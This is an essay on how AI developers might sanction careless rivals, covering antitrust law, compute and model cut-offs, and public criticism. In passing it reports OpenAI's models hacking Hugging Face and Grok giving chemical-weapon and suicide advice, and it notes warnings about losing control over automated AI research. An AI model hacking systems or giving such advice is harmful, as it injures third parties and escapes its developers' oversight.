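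EU law is at least as strict. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and the Commission regards a collective boycott as harmful by its nature, so the Commission doesn't have to prove the boycott's effects. Its guidelines favour standards bodies that let all competitors take part, work openly, offer access to the standard on fair terms and leave companies free to ignore it. A coalition that expelled companies for breaking its standard would no longer be open to everyone, and the standard would hardly be optional. The coalition could still qualify for an exemption if it brought benefits that consumers shared, restricted competition no more than necessary and didn't eliminate competition.

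Companies that cooperate can also break EU law by agreeing to do too little. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* recounts that the Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. AI developers would face a similar risk if they treated a common safety standard as a maximum.

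### Exemptions for safety cooperation

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may stop even cooperation that would be lawful and useful, such as joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources. The law has also become less clear. In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described arrangements they would normally leave alone. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026, but had still not issued one months after the May deadline.

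Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would require government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. They can both be right, since those talks appear to be about safety measures and not a joint slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

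Officials have been unreceptive to an antitrust exemption but open to narrower help. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more receptive. He said that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and offered to meet with any developer that had a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes two models for narrower help. One is a 2014 policy statement in which both agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without antitrust trouble. The other is a business-review letter, in which the department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. Neither would stop a private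 lawsuit.

Congress has also considered a narrow exemption, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. By September it had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would protect much of what the Forum's members already do, but not a decision to expel one of them. An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives joint research ventures only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

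### Higher standards or a cartel

Critics of exclusive coalitions think that safety is often an excuse. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wanted an exemption to build a cartel. *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model may come out. It also cites a claim that Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium whose members get exclusive access to a powerful model for security work, could violate the Sherman Act. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, adds that a large company can afford to comply with complicated safety rules, while a ten-person start-up can't.

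David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and competition in the end, and that the law already protects the restrictions such an agreement needs. Defenders of a coalition can also point out that competition may make developers careless, which is the problem the coalition would be meant to solve.

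Both accounts could be true of the same coalition. Its members would make the world safer by expelling a careless rival, and would also gain some of its customers. They would be like the paid punishers in Alam and Rai's experiments, whose bonuses did no harm once the rules protected players who had shared.

A safety coalition could limit itself in a similar way. It could publish requirements that a small company can meet, let outside evaluators decide whether a member has broken them, give the member a hearing, and readmit it once it complies. Those rules would partly address the charge that the coalition is a cartel and would probably help in court, but they would also make exclusion slower.

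## Can an AI developer cut a rival off from compute or models?

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX could refuse computing power (compute) to some of their rivals, and any AI developer can stop a rival from using its models. In the known cases, no company did either to punish a rival for low safety effort. Losing compute would hurt a developer badly, but long contracts and lost revenue discourage suppliers from withdrawing it. Losing access to another company's models hurts much less, because a developer can use its own models or buy access from someone else.

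### Who can refuse compute

Training and running frontier models takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and cloud companies install them in data centres and rent them out. Most AI developers, including Anthropic, only buy or rent chips, so they have no compute to withhold from rivals, though their own suppliers could cut them off.

Nvidia could probably do the most damage by refusing a customer, but it earns more when more companies build large models. A refusal might not stop the customer either. Anthropic, for example, runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

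Governments can forbid sales altogether. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A company can lobby for such controls, as Anthropic has, but only a state can impose them. The controls may slow developers that the US government distrusts. But because they apply to whole countries, a Chinese developer can't regain access to the chips by testing its models more carefully, so the controls give it no reason to take more care.

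A government could instead make export licences depend on safety conduct, so that access to chips would work like access to members' markets in Nordhaus's climate club. The Biden administration took a step in this direction in January 2025 with a rule that tied some large chip purchases abroad to security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its stronger chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, a condition unrelated to safety.

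### Renting from a competitor

Google builds its own frontier models and rents compute to Anthropic and OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend \$111 billion on contracts with Google, \$110 billion with Amazon and \$31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses all the capacity.

These contracts probably wouldn't let Google refuse supply because it disapproved of a customer's safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft usually can't be cancelled unless a serious breach goes uncorrected. Weak safety testing would be a breach only if the contract required better testing, and published accounts of the contracts mention no such requirement. Cloud companies' general terms forbid illegal and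 harmful uses, which might give them grounds to act after a disaster but probably not before one.

A supplier's rights are less clear than Anthropic's payment obligations. Mint's *Explained* mentions only one ground for ending the Amazon contract, a material breach by Amazon, and that provision would protect Anthropic rather than Amazon.

The cloud companies also resell Anthropic's models, which gives them a second way to apply pressure. Mint reports that about \$7.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or 48%, came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some customers would presumably buy from Anthropic directly if a cloud company stopped offering its models. Amazon would also be risking the \$13 billion it has invested in Anthropic since 2023.

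### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX will soon have more freedom to withdraw. It absorbed Musk's company xAI in February 2026, and in May it agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre, Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter.

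The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic could pay up to \$120.5 billion through 2029, or about \$3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Neither side can cancel one part of the deal before January 2027 or the other part before March 2027. After those dates, either can cancel on 90 days' notice. Gizmodo reports that Musk said SpaceX asked for the short commitment.

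Musk has also announced something like a safety condition. In posts quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". He said he was impressed by what senior Anthropic staff told him about their work on this. He also claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) notes that the press release didn't mention this right and that it's unclear whether the contract does.

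This is the closest a supplier is known to have come to making compute depend on a developer's safety conduct. But it's too vague for a developer to know what conduct would protect its access. Musk's earlier complaint about Anthropic had little to do with catastrophic risk. In February he called its model "misanthropic and evil" because he thought it was biased against several groups, including whites, Asians and men. He also wouldn't need to prove any harm if he gave 90 days' notice.

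A cut-off would also cost SpaceX money. IBTimes UK reports that a single customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. If demand for compute stays high, SpaceX might replace this income quickly and so lose little from the sanction. Infobae had found no report of a cancellation notice by mid-November.

Anthropic would lose a large share of its compute if SpaceX cut it off. Anthropic will pay about \$37 billion a year for SpaceX's capacity, and Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute deals will together average \$103 billion a year once delivered. SpaceX may therefore supply roughly a third of the capacity, though this is a crude estimate because prices and delivery dates differ. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went on training, research and internal use.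 If Anthropic lost a third of its compute and still served every customer, the compute left for this work would fall by about half.

A rival cut off from compute could rebuild its supply over time. Anthropic has started to lease chips itself and place them in data centres that partners run for it. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to \$567 billion on computing capacity* describes this as a way to depend less on suppliers that also compete with Anthropic. A threat to withhold compute will probably become less effective as developers make such arrangements.

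### Cut-offs from models

Developers have used their control over models more often than suppliers have used their control over compute. None of the stated reasons in the table concerns safety conduct, meaning how carefully the excluded company tests and protects its own models.

| Date | What happened | Main stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude | OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, and compute was short | Commercial |
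| August 2025 | Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude | OpenAI had broken terms that protect Anthropic from competing products | Commercial |
| September 2025 | Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in China and other unsupported countries | Their governments could demand data or other help | Security, partly commercial |
| April 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws | Security |
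| August 2026 | OpenAI gave notice to Cursor | Musk's companies had broken earlier agreements | Commercial and security |

Anthropic gave Windsurf, a tool for writing software with AI, less than five days' notice before cutting its access to Claude. OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. That deal fell through, and Windsurf regained access in July after a different company bought it. Its access therefore depended on who was likely to own it.

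In the OpenAI case, Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool before GPT-5's release. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test each other's models. Anthropic kept access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation, and later that month the two companies published tests of each other's models for signs of dangerous behaviour. A developer can therefore withhold a product from a rival without giving up safety work that benefits both.

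The ban on Chinese-owned companies cost Anthropic more. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic argued that these companies could be forced to cooperate with intelligence services and could use Claude to improve competing models. As with export controls, an excluded company couldn't regain access by taking more care.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor came closer to punishing conduct. Cursor is a coding tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. SpaceX completed its \$60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then.

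OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). OpenAI added that it now had a greater duty to make sure customers followed its terms when using its upcoming model, Astra.

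These complaints are about how SpaceX might treat OpenAI's models, not how well SpaceX tests its own. The contract also let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so OpenAI would not have had the same right if Cursor's old owners had become careless.

OpenAI also stood to gain from the withdrawal, much like the punishers in Alam and Rai's experiments who earned a bonus for each fine. The research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the move made model access a competitive tool and strengthened OpenAI's own coding product, Codex.

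Cursor had little to fear in the short run. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Musk said he couldn't care less. Users could have switched to Claude or Cursor's own models. They could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI directly, though this wouldn't have worked for autocomplete and several other features, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Losing every future OpenAI model would have mattered more over time.

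Truell also said that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Other customers may have noticed how quickly a supplier can stop being neutral. A developer that cuts off one customer gives the rest a reason to keep a second supplier, which weakens any later threat to cut them off.

OpenAI let the November deadline pass and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The tool, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains access to Astra. The agreement also strengthens protections on how the models and their outputs can be used, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

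If the threat won those protections, this is the best example so far of a developer using exclusion to change what a rival does. It's hard to know whether it did, because the companies haven't published the terms and OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses about the reasons. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought, or to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. If the first guess is right, OpenAI gave in because the sanction would have cost it too much revenue.

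### Models that only selected users receive

Developers sometimes withhold a new model from nearly everyone. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to members of its Project Glasswing consortium, and to some other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

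Both companies chose users mainly by how much good they could do with the model and how likely they were to misuse it. In principle, the companies could also require a rival to meet a safety standard before giving it access. But a careless developer without access would find the flaws in its own systems more slowly, which is also the drawback of withholding safety research. The benefit of early access also shrinks once other companies' models reach the same level.

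### How much a model cut-off hurts

A developer that trains frontier models can replace a withheld model with its own. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX was already training a model with Cursor before it completed the purchase. A company without its own model can use open models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

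Four months is only a rough estimate of the setback, because models that do equally well on tests can differ in everyday use, and a company needs its own compute to run an open model at scale. But a developer of closed models can't withdraw an open model that others have already downloaded.

A rival could also lose some help with its research. Suppose the best outside model makes its researchers 20% faster and the best substitute makes them 15% faster (both numbers are invented). Even if the rival were certain to lose access to the best model for a year, it would lose only about two weeks of progress, far less than the three months gained by cutting safety testing in the earlier example.

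Distillation is the main reason a cut-off might hurt more than this. If a developer keeps up partly by training on a rival's outputs, losing access to them could make it fall further behind. A cut-off would also make open models a worse substitute if their developers rely on distillation to stay within four months of the leaders. But cut-offs are hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

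### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

A developer can also be excluded for refusing to relax its limits on how its models are used. In 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to \$200 million with the US Defense Department. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

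Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. The formal designation in March barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Defense Department.

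The department argued that the law and elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. It also said it had no wish to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also pointed out that the department had called the company a security risk while threatening to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

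The first court decisions differed. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

Whether this counts as punishing a high contributor depends on how one sees the developer's limits. If they made AI safer for everyone, other developers may have learned that keeping such limits hurts their business. If the developer was using them to make a decision that belonged to the government, the department was right to look for another supplier, though that wouldn't by itself justify the supply-chain designation. A government could also use its buying power the opposite way, by refusing to buy from developers that fall short of a safety standard.

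OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order, which gave the department a substitute and made it easier to exclude Anthropic. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, though critics doubted that the wording was as strict as Anthropic's. Replacing Claude in systems that already relied on it was harder, and Trump allowed six months to do it.

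Even at its full value, the contract was worth only about 1% of the \$16.3 billion in revenue that Mint reports for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The greater danger was that military contractors and other cautious customers would leave. But Anthropic's revenue rose from about \$4.7 billion in the first quarter to \$11.6 billion in the second, just after the designation. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and the California ruling limited the damage, so the exclusion's cost can't be worked out from these figures. Still, Anthropic's case shows that a developer with many other customers can hold to its limits against its own government and keep growing.

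## Can public criticism do the work of a sanction?

Public criticism can partly replace a sanction, mostly where the demand is easy to meet and nearly everybody agrees with it. In laboratory experiments, disapproval that took no money from its target raised contributions by about half as much as fines did. Some AI developers have published missing documents after criticism, but it's hard to find one that gave up anything valuable because of it.

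### Disapproval that costs nothing

A fine takes money and also expresses disapproval. In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) tried to separate the two effects. They formed groups of four at Purdue University and in Lyon. Each player had an endowment of 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 on each token contributed. The groups played ten rounds without sanctions, ten with them and ten more without.

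In the middle rounds, members saw what the others had contributed and could give each of them up to ten points. In some groups, each point reduced the target's earnings for the round by 10% and cost the giver money. In the others, points did not affect anyone's earnings and only showed how strongly the giver disapproved.

| | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 |
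|---|---|---|
| Fines | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Disapproval points | 6.6 | 9.0 |

Fines raised contributions by 26% of the endowment, while disapproval raised them by 12%, about as much as a leader's example adds in the pooled studies. Some of the increase may be a restart effect, because no group played the middle rounds without points. But the last ten rounds also began with a restart, and all 23 groups contributed less in them than in the middle ten.

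At first, disapproval worked as well as fines, with no measurable difference in contributions in rounds 11 to 15, but by round 20 contributions were significantly higher with fines. If average contributions were equal in rounds 11 to 15, the gap in rounds 16 to 20 must have averaged about 4 tokens. Even then, the two kinds of group earned similar amounts, because disapproval, unlike fines, destroyed no money.

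Disapproval from a single member had little effect. On average, members who received disapproval points contributed more in the next round only if they had received more than 15 of the possible 30. One member could give at most ten, so at least two had to disapprove. With fines, a single point was enough to raise the average contribution. Masclet and colleagues suggest that disapproval works only when the target sees some consensus behind it, whereas one determined member can keep contributions high with fines. Every member could give points, so the experiment doesn't show how well disapproval would work if only a leader could express it.

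Disapproval also worked less well when Masclet and colleagues formed new groups every round, and members contributed only 5.0 tokens with disapproval points available. That figure comes from just three sessions, but it suggests people partly read disapproval as a warning about what the others would do next. Similarly, votes too few to expel anyone had less effect near the end in two of Cinyabuguma and colleagues' three treatments.

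Mahmood and colleagues (2022) also found that symbolic sanctions raise contributions. Noussair and Tucker (2005) found that fines and disapproval together produced higher contributions and earnings than either did alone. Criticism may therefore be more useful alongside a sanction than in place of one.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, a report on how the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) calls such reports an industry standard. Shortly before the release, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X.

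Researchers at rival companies criticized xAI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that it had published nothing about safety tests, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He said that xAI's Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek usually publish system cards. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's omission reckless.

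xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. The critics may have caused this, but EU duties for general-purpose models began to apply in the same month, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice. It might have published the card without any criticism.

The document also led to little visible safety work. A year later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that would make its release decisions depend on the results of its danger tests.

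### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, has had outside experts grade AI companies since 2024. It hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. The latest scores come from the institute's two-page summary, and those from a year earlier come from the Summer 2025 edition. A C is worth 2.0 points and a D is worth 1.0.

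| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
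| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

If bad grades shamed companies into taking more care, those with the worst grades should have improved most. The four companies with a D or an F in July 2025 gained 0.01 points on average over the next year, while the three with better grades gained 0.15. Most of this difference is due to xAI, whose score fell by nearly half. The other three low-graded companies gained 0.21 on average. The institute also changed its indicators between editions, so small changes in score are weak evidence.

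Of the companies with low grades, Meta seems the most likely to have responded to its grade. It rose from sixth place to fourth between December and July, after publishing a more detailed safety framework and offering rewards to people who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. But five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta may have been preparing for regulators.

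Other companies can ignore the index. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the index's survey. Mistral said the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

The grades also did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening or dropping pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents these changes as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them.

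The reviewers told Anthropic to reverse its change, yet its overall score barely changed. A broad grade puts little pressure on any one decision. If the index's six categories count equally, a company whose safety framework grade falls by a full letter loses only 0.17 points overall, which it can recover by publishing more in other categories.

A narrower complaint had more effect on OpenAI. According to the institute's July 2025 report, OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after journalists revealed highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company. OpenAI could answer this complaint by publishing a document, and anyone could check whether it had done so.

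### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work.

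The letter criticises a shared predicament rather than any one company, which made it easier to sign, even for Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories also disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction.

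Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing from the signatories' employers.

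These endorsements are weak evidence of influence. Anthropic had already argued in June that the world should have the option to slow down, and its chief executive signed the letter. OpenAI supported a future option without giving up anything at the time. Stronger evidence would be a company changing its position after its employees signed, but neither Google nor Meta did so publicly.

The strongest public disagreement came in September, after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that companies already have a reason to make their models safe, because customers won't want AI agents that don't do what they're asked. He said Meta had delayed its agent Muse over safety and security concerns without first calling on others to do the same (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also pointed to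 the legal liability companies risk if their models cause harm (Mint, *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*).

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed that a company should stop if its product isn't safe, but thought companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". In a later interview, covered in Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, he said the United States should go as fast as possible whatever anybody else does. Huang has a commercial motive too, because Nvidia sells chips.

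By mid-September President Trump had criticised Amodei's proposal, so the employees had not persuaded the head of the government they appealed to.

### Too many causes at once

It's hard to credit criticism with any particular change. In the summer of 2026, a week before the employees' letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the letter, Altman said in a podcast interview that the pace of development might have to slow, and mentioned the questions the hack had raised. He might have said the same without the letter.

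In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of putting the race for advanced AI ahead of safety. Within days, Anthropic made its embedded-evaluator pledge, and OpenAI promised to match it. Coxon's warning may have hastened the pledges, or Anthropic may have been preparing its own for weeks. Customers' worries and possible new laws also gave the companies reason to make such pledges.

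The Future of Life Institute could test its own influence with an experiment. The latest edition of its report gives the nine companies 30 recommendations. In the next edition, the institute could publish a random half of a similar list and keep the rest private, then count how many from each half the companies had adopted a year later. With 15 recommendations in each half, the experiment could detect only a large effect, but incidents and laws would affect both halves about equally. The institute would have to withhold some useful advice for a year.

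### Who is believed

A rival has a reason to attack a release whether or not it is careless, so its criticism tells outsiders little. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has tested a model carelessly. A rival would criticise a careless release 90% of the time and a careful one 60% of the time. One of the developer's own employees would speak out 30% of the time if the testing was careless and 3% if it was careful. (All these numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule,

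$$\frac{P(\text{careless}\mid\text{criticism})}{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{criticism})}=\frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})}\times\frac{P(\text{criticism}\mid\text{careless})}{P(\text{criticism}\mid\text{careful})}$$

The rival's criticism raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to 39%, and the employee's raises it from 30% to 81%. If the employee stays silent, the estimate falls only to 24%, because most employees would say nothing in either case.

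A critic's motives matter less when people can check the claim. Barak worked for a competitor, but anyone could see that Grok 4 had no system card. His doubt about whether xAI had done any safety training was harder to check. Musk has suggested that leading companies let competitors test their models before release. A competitor would still have a motive to find faults, but others could repeat its tests.

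Amodei has argued against attacking competitors as unsafe. He said in September that when one company has an incident, the others should examine their own records. That is probably wise for a company that has had incidents of its own, and it makes any criticism the company does offer more believable. But a company that followed this advice strictly would give up the easiest way to put pressure on a careless rival.

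Employees who criticise their own company risk their jobs and the value of their shares. Coxon gave up his job, and his posts drew more than 100 million views. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Signing a letter is safer when the chief executive has signed too. In a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. A sceptic could see the letter as support for Anthropic's policy, although hundreds of signatures came from its competitors.

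Outside evaluators don't sell a competing model, but they can have political aims. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers for the index, is president of Encode, which helped organise the employees' letter. This doesn't make her grades wrong, and the institute averages them with six others. Evaluators who can see a company's internal records can also support claims that rivals and reviewers of public documents can't.

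### Compared with exclusion

A developer can publicly criticize a rival without a coalition or control over anything the rival wants. Acting alone also avoids most of the antitrust problem, and the rival keeps its access to safety research and warnings about attacks.

Critics can also target the leader, whereas followers in the Jena experiment could not sanction theirs. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, their highest-graded company, for its retreat on pausing and for its military work. Mistaken criticism may also do less damage than a mistaken sanction. In Masclet and colleagues' experiment, people who had contributed more than average tended to give less after a fine, but not after disapproval points.

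However, companies can retaliate against critics. The reviewers said that Meta's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined its whistleblowing policy. Employees who fear for their careers may keep quiet, just as people in Nikiforakis's experiment punished less when their targets could retaliate.

Criticism is weakest when meeting the demand is expensive and the industry disagrees about it. Most leading developers already published system cards, so xAI stood out when it didn't publish one. The industry has no such consensus on the pace of development, and a developer that wants to keep going can cite Zuckerberg and Huang in its defense.

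By Zuckerberg's argument, critics could impose a stronger penalty if customers left careless companies. Customers have a reason to avoid agents that disobey them, but less reason to avoid agents that do exactly what they ask and harm someone else. The victim may not be a customer. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have prevented the July attack by refusing to buy OpenAI's models.
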